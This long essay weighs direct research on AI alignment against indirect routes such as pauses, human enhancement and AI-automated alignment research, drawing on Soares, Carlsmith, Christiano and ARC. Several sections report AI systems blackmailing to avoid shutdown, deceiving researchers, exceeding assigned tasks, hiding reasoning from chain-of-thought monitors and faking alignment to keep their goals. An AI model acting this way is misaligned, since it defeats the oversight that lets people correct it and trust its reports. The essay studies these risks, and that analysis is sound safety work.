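# Solving the hardest AI alignment problems directly, or finding ways around them

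## What it would mean to go around an alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and not to seek power they did not intend it to have. It looks hardest for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task. Engineers build a modern AI by repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times and then studying the result, rather than by writing its aims into it line by line. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed". A system made this way can have aims nobody chose, and its makers may not notice.

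Alignment researchers most want to prevent loss of control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities or escaping from the computers it runs on. Control is lost when AIs go rogue on such a scale, and people correct them so poorly, that rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Many AIs with different motives could bring this about by each going rogue, even if they fight or trade with one another, just as humans came to dominate other species without any one group planning it. Giving AIs power willingly does not count as loss of control, but an AI that already runs a company's security can do more harm if it later goes rogue.

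Researchers who take this danger seriously disagree about whether to work on it directly or indirectly. Direct work is technical research on the core difficulty of steering a highly capable AI's aims. An indirect route is any plan that makes a hard alignment problem easier or unnecessary to solve by changing something else, such as who does the research, the sort of AI that companies build, or how long society waits before building it.

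### The sharp left turn

Going around an alignment problem makes sense only if solving it directly is very hard. The best-known account of the difficulty comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. He argued in 2022 that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment, meaning that its abilities will carry over to situations unlike those in training better than its good behaviour will. Soares expects some team eventually to train a system that generalises well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He expects that, at the same moment, the good behaviour that training seemed to have instilled will turn out to be shallow. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

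His model is human evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an organism gets copies of its genes into later generations. Our ancestors evolved hunger and sexual desire rather than the goal of genetic fitness itself, and in their surroundings these drives produced much the same behaviour. When human intelligence later increased sharply, people became able to reason about genetic fitness explicitly, but they did not adopt it as their reason for eating and having sex, and they invented condoms. The abilities they had evolved carried over even to rocketry, which had played no part in natural selection, but their motives no longer matched the criterion of genetic fitness.

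Soares explains this difference between abilities and aims by arguing that a system can learn the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking from many different tasks. Those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, much as countless facts about bags of apples rest on arithmetic. Training therefore pulls a system towards general competence from almost any starting point, but nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its makers prefer. Competence also undermines habits added by training, such as accepting shutdown, because a system with almost any goal will achieve it better by staying switched on. Soares imagines a company that trains AIs in games to follow instructions, avoid strip-mining the landscape and let certain characters remove them from play. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. After the turn, the AIs keep their skills but lose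 their corrigibility, meaning their willingness to be corrected, changed or shut down.

Soares compares this problem to mastering a scientific field and doesn't think it is superhumanly difficult. His pessimism comes mostly from how few people he sees working on it.

Researchers disagree about whether any such turn lies ahead. Soares lists the usual replies, which are that natural selection optimised stupidly, that humans may not be so far above the evolutionary trend, or that the invention of culture made the difference and AI cannot repeat it. He also grants that people have better odds than natural selection had, because they can foresee the trouble and adjust their training. Newer replies draw on how AI has developed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (early 2026) describes the views of Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would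 be enough. He argues that language models learn from human writing and so understand human values fairly well from the start. He also argues that progress has been so smooth, and new models so expensive, that no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, which lets developers fail many times and learn from it.

The point about human values barely weakens Soares's argument. He expected models to answer moral questions well, and he worries about what a system will act on rather than what it understands. The point about smooth progress is a stronger objection, because the comparison with evolution needs a fairly abrupt change. But progress could also look smooth so far if the threshold were still ahead, and Soares cannot say in advance where it lies. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting until it is too late. He calls this an inconvenient property of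 his model, but it is also a reason to be less confident in the model than he is.

### How solved alignment is said to be at the end of 2026

The evidence of improvement comes from the companies' own tests. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) describes the measure that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, considers its best. An AI agent sets up a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get the model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Fairly simple additions to the training data essentially eliminated one well-known failure, in which models would blackmail people to avoid being switched off.

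Yet Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, calls all of this alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models produced. Hubinger (2025), also at Anthropic, makes the same point in more detail in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which divides the problem in two. Outer alignment is the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, and in November 2025 he thought developers had not yet encountered it. Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. He thought developers had encountered this problem, but in an easy form, because the misaligned models they caught had written out their bad reasoning openly.

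Hubinger also estimated the probability of three catastrophic failures of inner alignment. At the start of 2024 he gave 5–10% to misalignment arising just from training a model to predict text, 10–15% to later training accidentally bringing out a misaligned persona, and 20–25% to misalignment from heavy training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. Two years later he had cut the estimate for text prediction to 1–5%. Training on long tasks still worried him most, because little of it had happened. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence. An agent with long-term goals of its own has a reason to act aligned so that training doesn't change those goals, and once it acts this way, rewarding results no longer corrects it.

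The improving scores are evidence against the fear that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) would make models uncontrollably deceptive, a fear Leike himself took seriously early in 2025. They are only weak evidence against the sharp left turn, because both Soares and the optimists predicted the improvement that Leike reports. Soares wrote in 2022 that AIs would get better on alignment measures before the turn, and that this would create a false sense of security.

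The easy mode has gradually been ending since then. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that machine intelligence was starting to exceed human intelligence in transformative ways, and that OpenAI could rely less and less on its main check, reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, and some of his evidence resembles a mild version of what Soares described, with alignment generalising less well than ability, though not suddenly. In an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere in training. Pachocki also warns that a model with generally aligned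 habits of thought can learn to bend its thoughts to suit very difficult objectives if trained hard enough on them.

The improvement has not been steady, either. Pachocki described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At the end of the same month, OpenAI cancelled the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. The tests caught this misalignment, so it was still a kind that people can detect. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March post on the blog Windows on Theory, had described the general pattern that models become more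 aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

Expert opinion has diverged accordingly. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment, as Transformer reports. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). He does not claim the figure is precise. He uses it to mean that several fundamental debates are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. Hubinger said in September that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was above 10%, and that Anthropic had not found a way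 to align superintelligence, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*. At the pessimistic end, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, calls extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like present methods.

The disagreement is mostly about whether today's methods will keep working as systems become more capable. None of these people claims to have shown a method working on systems whose work humans cannot check. Pachocki, whose company has a commercial reason to say otherwise, concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

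### Avoiding, handling and solving

Carlsmith starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding loss of control, and Benefits means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, that is, the good such systems could do if they tried and people let them. Only access is required, so a society that could cure cancer with AI but decides not to has still achieved Benefits. The alignment problem exists because pursuing Benefits can lead to loss of control, which counts as failure.

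Achieving both Safety and Benefits is *victory*. For example, people might remain in charge and have access to superhuman medical research, whatever kind of mind does it. Safety without Benefits is *costly non-failure*, as when governments permanently ban superintelligence and give up the cures it could have provided. Carlsmith observes that humanity is currently safe without the benefits but still faces the threat.

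He then asks what people built along the way.

- *Avoiding* the problem means never building superintelligent agents at all. Scientists might instead run accurate emulations of human brains at high speed and get much of the same work from them.
- *Handling* it means building such agents and staying safe, without becoming able to draw safely on their main abilities. People might confine them to mathematics and rely on other minds for everything else.
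- *Solving* it means building the agents and being able to draw on those abilities safely. Carlsmith pictures honest and helpful assistants, far more capable than today's, who among other things help design their own successors.

Avoiding or handling the problem can lead to either victory or costly non-failure, depending on whether some other source of labour provides the benefits. Solving the problem is a victory by definition.

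Carlsmith's standard for solving the problem is lower than the word "solving" suggests. He does not require a method that works at every higher level of intelligence, a method that keeps pace with the most reckless competitor, or permanent safety. He does not even require that the next few decades go well, since one developer may succeed when somebody else's rogue AI is already at large. For him, the main point of success is that it would bring safe superintelligent help with all of these further problems.

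Carlsmith also doesn't require AIs that fully share human values. That requirement comes from an older picture in which a superintelligence pursues its long-term goals without limit and nobody can contain or correct it, so a small error in the goals ruins everything. Carlsmith doubts several parts of that picture. His doubts matter for indirect routes because anyone who accepts the picture will think that handling the problem is hopeless and that a partly aligned AI is of little use for anything important.

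### Making a problem unnecessary, or more tractable

An indirect route can remove the need to solve a hard problem, or it can make the problem easier to solve. If AI tools with no goals of their own could supply the science people want, nobody would need to know how to steer a superintelligent agent. That could remain true permanently, but only if nobody ever builds such an agent. A temporary halt to AI development removes the need for a solution only while the halt lasts. Other indirect routes make the problem easier to solve by putting more researchers or more capable ones to work on it, or by giving researchers more time.

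Postponing a problem and making it more tractable call for different scrutiny. Anyone who proposes a delay should explain what comes after it. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith calls such intermediate goals "waystations" and says that a good one makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there. If a plan makes the problem more tractable, somebody still has to find the answer, and somebody has to be able to tell that it is right. Some plans do both. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders favour a global pause followed by research by people with enhanced abilities. The pause would postpone the problem, and the enhancement would make it more tractable.

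### What nature sets and what people can change

How much any of this helps depends on how hard the problem is, and nobody knows that. Carlsmith separates the two unknowns. The *problem profile* is the set of technical facts that nature has fixed: which kinds of training produce AIs that scheme, for example, or how much performance developers lose if they keep an AI's reasoning readable. The *competence profile* is the range of problem profiles on which a civilisation would avoid failure. The overall chance of avoiding failure combines them:

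$$P(\text{no failure}) = \sum_i P(\text{profile } i) \times P(\text{no failure} \mid \text{profile } i)$$

As an invented example, suppose the problem has a 50% chance of being easy, 30% of being moderately hard and 20% of being very hard, and that civilisation's chances of surviving these cases are 95%, 50% and 5%. Its overall chance of survival is then 63.5%. A plan that adds twenty percentage points in the moderately hard case raises the total by six points, while one that adds twenty in the very hard case raises it by four. So a plan that works only if the problem is moderately hard can still be the better choice, and Carlsmith warns against putting all effort into guarantees for the worst case. He is just as uneasy about plans that amount to dying if the problem turns out to be hard. If the very hard case were more likely than the moderately hard one, the second plan would help more,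 and much of the disagreement over direct and indirect work is about how likely each case is.

In Carlsmith's account, every developer has a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Competence depends mainly on three factors. *Safety progress* widens the range. *Risk evaluation* shows where the range and the frontier lie. *Capability restraint* is the ability to slow, steer or stop development when safety requires it. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime is gone. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra required both risk evaluation and restraint.

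One careful developer is not enough, because several are building AI at once and each fears that another will get ahead. Carlsmith therefore counts shared research, common testing standards and enforceable rules among the things that determine each developer's performance. He also describes a *backdrop capacity* that supports the three factors, by which he means how healthy, well informed, well governed and able to cooperate a society is in general.

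Five positions in the debate fit into this scheme roughly as follows. Better public reasoning fits least well, because it could contribute to any of the outcomes. Having AI systems do the research depends on their becoming useful enough before they become too dangerous.

| Position | Outcome it aims at | What happens to the hard problem | Where it mainly acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the core problem directly | Solving | Human researchers answer it | Safety progress |
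| Have AI systems solve it | Solving | More tractable, through AI labour | Safety progress |
| Build AI that does not raise it | Avoiding, with the benefits if the designs are good enough | Unnecessary, while nobody builds superintelligent agents | Safety progress and capability restraint |
| Halt development and enhance people | Avoiding at first, then solving | Unnecessary for a time, then more tractable | Capability restraint, then safety progress through abler researchers |
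| Improve how society reasons and coordinates | Any of the three | More tractable, or postponed where society chooses to wait | Risk evaluation, capability restraint and backdrop capacity |

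## The case for attacking the core problem directly

The main argument for direct work is the suspicion that plans for going around a hard problem can end up containing it. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, the 2022 post that followed his account of the sharp left turn, Soares examines about a dozen proposals, looking in each for the step that keeps a system aimed at the right thing once its abilities generalise far beyond training. Some plans include a method for that step, so successful research would remove much of the problem. Others take the step for granted, or leave it to another AI, another group of people or a later date.

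One example is eliciting latent knowledge, a programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on alignment. As Soares describes it, developers train a second system to report what the main AI knows, so that they can catch the AI when it first considers deception and train the tendency away. He sees two difficulties. First, much of the AI's new ability after the turn may develop outside training, just as most human technology accumulated through culture rather than genes, so there may be no training step at which developers can correct anything. Second, the AI may start thinking in concepts that the reporting system cannot decode. If the reporting system does keep up, it must be very capable itself, and developers then have to ensure that it reports truthfully.

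Soares finds the same gap in other proposals. Hubinger suggested that researchers find a training method that produces AIs both capable and aligned, then publish it so that everyone uses it. Soares objects that this plan assumes the solution and only adds the steps of publishing it and having everyone use it. Another researcher, Vivek Hebbar, argued that every training update teaches a system a little about what to value as well as how to succeed, so a perfect training objective would eventually produce both. Soares replies that this works only if all the system's gains come from training.

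John Wentworth's natural abstractions programme passes Soares's test. Wentworth's hypothesis is that facts about the world largely determine which concepts are useful, so people who understood those facts could recognise the concepts inside an alien mind and perhaps select the ones they want it to pursue. Soares doesn't believe the hypothesis in the form the plan needs, but he approves of the work because success would solve a large part of the problem. Passing his test therefore means that a plan targets the core problem, but is little evidence that the plan will work.

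By his rough count, three approaches, all supported by MIRI, directly addressed part of the core problem. Another might help if it went much better than he expected, and so might interpretability (the study of what happens inside trained networks) if researchers pursued it ambitiously enough. Two more might add a little safety, and at least nine relied on assuming the problem away or avoiding it.

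### The diamond problem inside truthful AI

Soares develops the argument most fully in discussing truthful AI, a proposal he attributes to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had co-written a paper on the subject. In Soares's version, developers train AIs to be truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting to deceive anyone and, if so, how to fix it. Soares asks how developers would make the system truthful and what would keep it truthful through the sharp left turn.

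Soares compares this with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody should want such a machine, but it is easier to specify, because its makers don't need it to be corrigible and the target is simple, since diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral lattice. Yet he thinks we have basically no idea how to build even this. Developers could train a system to make diamond-like things in a great many environments, but after the turn he would expect it to pursue something else, as humans did when they invented birth control.

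Truth is a much harder target than diamond. Any definition of it has to cover how the AI communicates with its operators and what goes on in their minds. It also has to settle which ways of translating the AI's foreign concepts into human ones count as manipulation, and what an honest speaker may leave out. So a team that could build a reliably truthful superintelligence would have solved a difficult problem of definition, and would also know how to keep a highly capable system directed at one thing the team chose, which is the part of the diamond problem nobody can do. The team would still have to make the system corrigible.

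Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction. It shows that anyone who can solve the second problem can use the answer to solve the first. The same reasoning applies if truthfulness is replaced with obedience, modesty, or diligence at alignment research. Any plan that needs a very capable AI to keep a chosen property needs an answer to the diamond problem, unless that property survives the turn more easily than others do.

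Soares allows for this exception but hadn't heard a good argument for it. The most likely candidate he discusses is deference. An AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of ethics to work out that its operators would object to being killed, so a fairly wide range of starting points might lead to low-impact, deferential behaviour. He agrees that deference may be an easier target than a full account of human values, but says this doesn't explain how to aim an AI at it or how to tell afterwards what the AI is aiming for. Since 2022, language models' grasp of human values has made the exception somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't settle what a far more capable system would act on.

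Cotton-Barratt replied that Soares had mistaken the purpose of the proposal. He and his co-authors hoped that norms of AI truthfulness would help society handle hard problems, including alignment, and that the topic would attract talented people whose results might carry over. The person who wrote most of their paper's appendix on alignment said much the same, and added that the hard parts of making a truthful AI resemble the hard parts of making an aligned one. This resemblance supports the reduction, though Soares had partly invented the plan he used it against. He had warned readers that most of his dialogues are with imaginary versions of the researchers, and that he had shown only a few of them to the people concerned.

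### Contingency plans without a plan A

Soares thinks it is good that some people believe they can avoid the core problem and pursue research to do so. He encourages attempts to form an alliance between AI developers, since it would relieve some of the time pressure. He considers sufficiently good global coordination "a win condition", but thought the world was nowhere near achieving it. He also wants more interpretability research, even at its present level of ambition.

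He complains that too little of the alignment field's effort goes into the central problem. He compares it to a field of pandemic preparedness that ignores the real disaster scenarios and spends most of its effort persuading people to eat well to strengthen their immune systems. He says the field has contingency plans but no plan A, so he forecasts "death by problem not assailed". He would think the odds might be favourable with a hundred fairly independent research programmes, each of which would solve the problem if it met its own goals, even if he doubted every one of them.

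That last point is the best reason to accept his advice without sharing his confidence. If each programme had an independent 2% chance of success, a hundred of them would give an 87% chance of at least one success. But that result depends almost entirely on the programmes being independent, and programmes that share a misunderstanding of the problem would fail together.

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, Wentworth (2022) similarly advises individual researchers to tackle the "Hamming problems", the most important problems in the field, instead of avoiding them. He says the most common mistake is to leave the difficult work to a later AI and focus on aligning that AI, without first learning what makes alignment difficult. The second is to argue that the hard parts would take too long, so one should plan as if they could be ignored. The third is to recruit other people in the hope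 that they will solve the hard parts. Wentworth thinks the hard parts are mostly things like understanding agency in general and what happens inside trained networks.

Wentworth's reason is that when a clever way of avoiding a problem fails, its inventor is no closer to solving the problem. He blames this for the fact that alignment research mostly fails to build on itself, though he is judging from experience and gives no cases. A commenter, Emrik, pointed out in reply that machine learning is a counterexample, because it is itself a way of avoiding hard parts. Engineers who could not explain how to recognise a face or translate a sentence trained networks to do it, and the networks worked. That success is also why nobody understands the networks, so the example supports both sides of the argument.

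Viktor Rehnberg, another commenter, asked researchers to choose their route before they attack its hardest part. People might prevent an AI catastrophe by building AI safely or by preventing anyone from building it, and it makes sense to prefer the easier path when choosing between these. The rule about facing hard problems applies once they have chosen. Wentworth agreed that by Hamming problems he means the hardest necessary steps on a given path. On this reading, a campaigner who takes on the hardest step in negotiating a halt is also following his advice, so the advice is not by itself a reason to favour technical work.

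### Research that takes years however many people do it

Hard conceptual work may also need an early start. Soares argued this in 2022 against people who justified speeding up AI by saying they were speeding up alignment research even more. In his hypothetical example, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of work. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces that adding people cannot shorten.

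If four people take the long pieces and $n$ others share the rest, the whole job takes roughly

$$T(n) = \max\left(25,\ \frac{900}{n}\right)\ \text{years}.$$

With 18 people on the shorter pieces, the research takes 50 years, and with 36 it takes 25. Adding more people doesn't shorten it further, because the work that must be done in sequence still takes 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years off, the researchers finish just in time. If faster progress brings it two years closer, they fail, even if that progress also lets them complete all 900 person-years of the parallel work.

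The numbers are invented, and Soares calls the picture a toy. His evidence for the serial part is historical. He doubts that general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, could have happened without a researcher spending years more or less alone reworking the basic concepts. He also argues that fields tend to form around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation learns well enough to replace. He thinks observing how current models behave is easier to divide among many people than finding the right concepts for thinking about minds.

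Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* supports the general point, calling it implausible that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the effort already is. But some theoretical work can be done in parallel. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of the group's researchers describes a central part of its mathematical work as "extremely parallelizable", because academics in different fields can each take a type of network or computation they know well. He says another part currently requires too much background to share out. How far a theoretical problem can be divided seems to depend on how well people have already formulated it.

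The serial argument also partly conflicts with Soares's complaint about neglect. If the bottleneck is a 25-year chain of thought, a hundred new researchers help mainly by raising the chance that one of them starts the right chain. In his survey of plans, Soares said the foundational work he liked best might take a century at the previous decade's pace, though early breakthroughs or having fifty researchers instead of three to six could shorten that. He did not expect to have time to finish the lines of research he could see. Dangerous AI may be a few years away, so a long serial requirement is a stronger argument for delaying AI, or for finding minds that think faster, than for starting 25 years of work now.

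### Is the hard part clear enough to attack?

Soares's most detailed critic, Paul Christiano, then head of ARC, replied in the comments to the 2022 post. He thinks researchers should find the hardest concrete problems they can understand and try to solve them, and accept that others will appear later. He thought Soares was relying on a broad intuition about where the hard part lies, which had barely been tested by experiment or formal reasoning and was too imprecise to set a field's priorities.

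Christiano accepted that AIs might gain abilities outside training, and he named four ways it could happen. An AI might search internally for good hypotheses or plans. Patterns of thought that happen to gain influence inside it might spread by a sort of natural selection. The AI might reason about how to think better, or it might invent new algorithms with risks of their own. He thought some of these were real problems, but none seemed fatal to him. If training had succeeded up to that point, an AI that redesigned its own thinking would try to stay aligned as it did so, though it might fail, as people might when building their successors.

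Much of the disagreement is about whether that "if" holds. Soares expects the good behaviour before the turn to be shallow, in which case the AI has no such intention to carry forward. Christiano's answer shows that growth outside training need not undo real alignment, but it gives no way to check that the alignment was real.

Christiano's argument was stronger on where the idea of a sharp left turn comes from. He said that if researchers had found many plausible methods, fixed every failure they could describe, and then watched the methods break for a common reason, "sharp left turn" might be a good name for the pattern. But existing methods failed in more basic ways, so nobody had such a collection of cases. Wentworth objected that stating the problem properly may be the hardest part, in which case anyone who works only on well-stated problems will automatically fail. Christiano explained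 that by "concrete" he meant being able to tell a specific story about how a particular plan goes wrong, which is a looser standard than a formal statement. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the simpler objection that he does not expect a sharp left turn. He agreed that the plans he favours hardly engage with one, because he is trying to solve alignment in the worlds he considers likely. For someone with his views, failing Soares's test means only that a plan does not address an improbable event. Richard Ngo, whom Soares had paired with Shah in one dialogue, gave Soares's view a probability of roughly 20%. That is too low to justify organising the whole field around the possibility, but high enough that it would be a mistake for almost nobody to work on it.

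Richard Hamming, the mathematician whose name Wentworth borrows, defined important problems in a way that is awkward for Wentworth. Hamming complained that many scientists never ask what the important problems in their field are. But by his definition, a problem is important when someone has a reasonable way to start on it, not because of the consequences of solving it. At Bell Laboratories, he and his colleagues ignored time travel, teleportation and antigravity because they had no way to attack them, even though solving any of the three would have brought a Nobel Prize and unlimited money.

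Wentworth's rule of thumb is almost the opposite. If a problem looks fairly solvable, he says, it probably isn't one of the hard parts. Only problems that look very hard but still offer a way in meet both criteria. Cotton-Barratt said he stayed away because he saw no way in. He could not see the hard part clearly and feared that a premature attempt would miss the point, so he preferred to build up related knowledge and check back periodically. Wentworth would answer that researchers create a way in by turning vague intuitions into precise questions, and that this is most of the job. Hamming's condition is therefore a reason to ask researchers in any direct programme how they plan to attack the problem, and by 2026 those in at least one programme had a detailed answer.

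### Direct work in 2025 and 2026

Few people do this kind of research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on "iterative alignment", which means adjusting models by optimising what they produce. Its estimates for theoretical programmes are far smaller. The counts of papers below come from its companion page, *Theory*.

| Programme | What its researchers want | Full-time staff | Papers |
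|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | AIs that keep their goals when they modify themselves | 1–10 | 4 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formal accounts of a network's behaviour that predict rare failures | 1–10 | 5 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety process works if given enough resources | 5–10 | 4 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Formal predictions of traits such as power-seeking | 1–10 | 10 |
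| Other corrigibility work | An understanding of what stops AIs accepting correction | 1–10 | 9 |
| High-actuation spaces | Ways to infer an AI's goals whatever it runs on | 1–10 | 7 |

These six ranges add up to between 10 and 60 people. The figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and mostly captured work that people can already write papers about. Not everything in the table would pass Soares's test. Still, his complaint about proportion would hold even if the figures were off by several times. Natural abstractions, which he had praised, accounts for another ten papers.

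ARC's programme on heuristic explanations has the most developed plan. Its researchers want to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic by analysing how the model works, without waiting for a catastrophe in a test. They would detect structure as it forms in the network during training, use it to improve an estimate of the model's behaviour, and then train the model until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low.

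ARC illustrates the difference from ordinary testing with a problem about prime factors. Let $\lambda(i)$ be $+1$ if $i$ has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number, and suppose we want the average of $\lambda$ over the first $N = 2^{30}$ whole numbers. A tester would check a sample of $m$ numbers and take their average. The alternative is to begin with a reason to think that the two values are equally common and unrelated from one number to the next, guess zero, and correct the guess only for the numbers checked:

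$$\text{sampling: } \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{checked}} \lambda(i) \qquad\qquad \text{mechanistic: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{checked}} \lambda(i)$$

If 1,000 checked numbers happened to sum to 100, sampling would give 0.1 and the mechanistic estimate would be about 0.0000001. Sampling assumes that unseen cases resemble the seen ones, which is dangerous when an AI may behave well only while people are testing it. The mechanistic estimate doesn't make that assumption, but it could also be badly wrong if its starting assumptions were wrong. ARC is betting that whenever this happens, there is a reason that somebody can find and include in the calculation.

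ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations for an algorithm to read, which need not make sense to a person and might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC now has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. It has also started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on such algorithms.

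Training fills networks with structure, and according to the 2026 account, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem involving trained networks. The group has spent little time on real-world data and very little on what to align a model to. Nobody has turned its idea for detecting good-looking behaviour that arises for the wrong reasons into a well-defined conjecture. Soares's old objection also applies, because an estimator built by watching the weights form would have trouble with abilities an AI picks up after training. But ARC's plan does aim at the step he cares about. It also grew partly out of the work on eliciting latent knowledge, which he had classed as avoiding the core problem. This counts against Wentworth's claim that such efforts produce nothing lasting.

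Christiano's reasons for returning to run ARC, given in *Returning to ARC* (2026), make a case for direct work that doesn't depend on a sharp left turn. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. He argues that going from a model that hacks a company to get a reward to one that tries to take over a government requires nothing conceptually new, only the same behaviour in a smarter system. If methods do break down, he expects emergency measures to gain only months or years. That time would be chaotic and human attention would be scarce, so some of the thinking has to happen beforehand.

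He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and estimates that its work over the next few years will cut the risk of an AI takeover by around a fiftieth, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a good chance of finding out within a year. He also concedes one of the main arguments against the project. Existing methods may well scale, and developers could still lose control by applying them badly, which more theory would do little to prevent.

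The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is even more pessimistic about the available options. In November 2025, after working on the core problem for about a decade, he published a guide for other researchers, *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*. Near the beginning, he tells readers that he doesn't especially think they should work on these problems. He considers it more important to stop research on AI capabilities, and he thinks human intelligence amplification is a better investment. The guide is for people who want to try anyway.

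His main exercise is a game in which a researcher proposes a complete design for a safe and useful AI, then breaks it by finding the fundamental reason it cannot work. He thinks researchers should do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He advises beginners to use complete designs, since someone who studies only components won't notice when a proposal has moved the difficulty from one part to another. After each failure, he wants them to state the broadest lesson they can, in the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", and then try to refute it. He recommends reading only a little of the existing literature, because the field has never produced a good list of its own problems. He also warns that the most important questions are hard to explain to funders and employers, so people who choose them will probably have less money, fewer collaborators and less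 recognition.

Benson-Tilsen says he offers all this without evidence and does not know whether his mentoring has succeeded. In the comments, he compares solving alignment to reaching the moon starting from the technology of ancient Greece. In his analogy, most current alignment research is like making better naked-eye sketches of the moon. Some interpretability work is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to lenses and telescopes, and the mathematical study of agents is like the early mathematics that led, after a very long time, to calculus. He suspects that some other approach could solve alignment within fifty years, but as far as he knows, nobody knows what it is.

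## The case for having AI systems solve the problem

The theoretical programmes aimed at the core problem employ a few dozen people, some of whom doubt they can finish in time. AI systems could supply far more labour. On this view, people only need to build AI systems that are good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to work out the rest, including how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI's former superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher at roughly human level, then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and align superintelligence in steps.

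Carlsmith defends the idea at length in two essays from 2025, *AI for AI safety* and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He used to judge how hard alignment is by imagining humans solving it alone, but he now thinks this was the wrong question. His alternative begins with an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", adapting Leike's phrase "minimum viable product".

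An aligned superintelligence would itself count as an alignment MVP, so an MVP can't be harder to build. Anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could therefore build an MVP first and have its help. People might also be able to build an MVP even if they couldn't build an aligned superintelligence on their own. So automated research is feasible whenever the humans-only approach is, and perhaps in other cases as well. This doesn't show that either approach is feasible, and Carlsmith accepts that both may fail. Society would then have to leave superintelligence unbuilt or find more capable human researchers.

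Critics sometimes mock the plan as asking AIs to do our alignment homework. Carlsmith replies that nobody says this about using AIs for cancer research, or for making AI more capable, which everyone expects AIs to take over gradually.

### Two feedback loops

That expectation is also why Carlsmith considers the plan urgent. In the *capabilities feedback loop*, AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed up research further. In the *safety feedback loop*, people use AI systems they can already run safely to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable systems to improve it further. Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean using the safety loop intensively enough to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

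He considers automated alignment research the most important application, but AIs could strengthen any of his three factors. They could secure the world's software against rogue AIs, build tests and forecast risks, or help rival developers negotiate a slowdown and verify that everyone keeps to it. He expects disaster if safety work continues at human speed while AIs accelerate everything else, unless the problem is fairly easy or society can hold back development for a long time.

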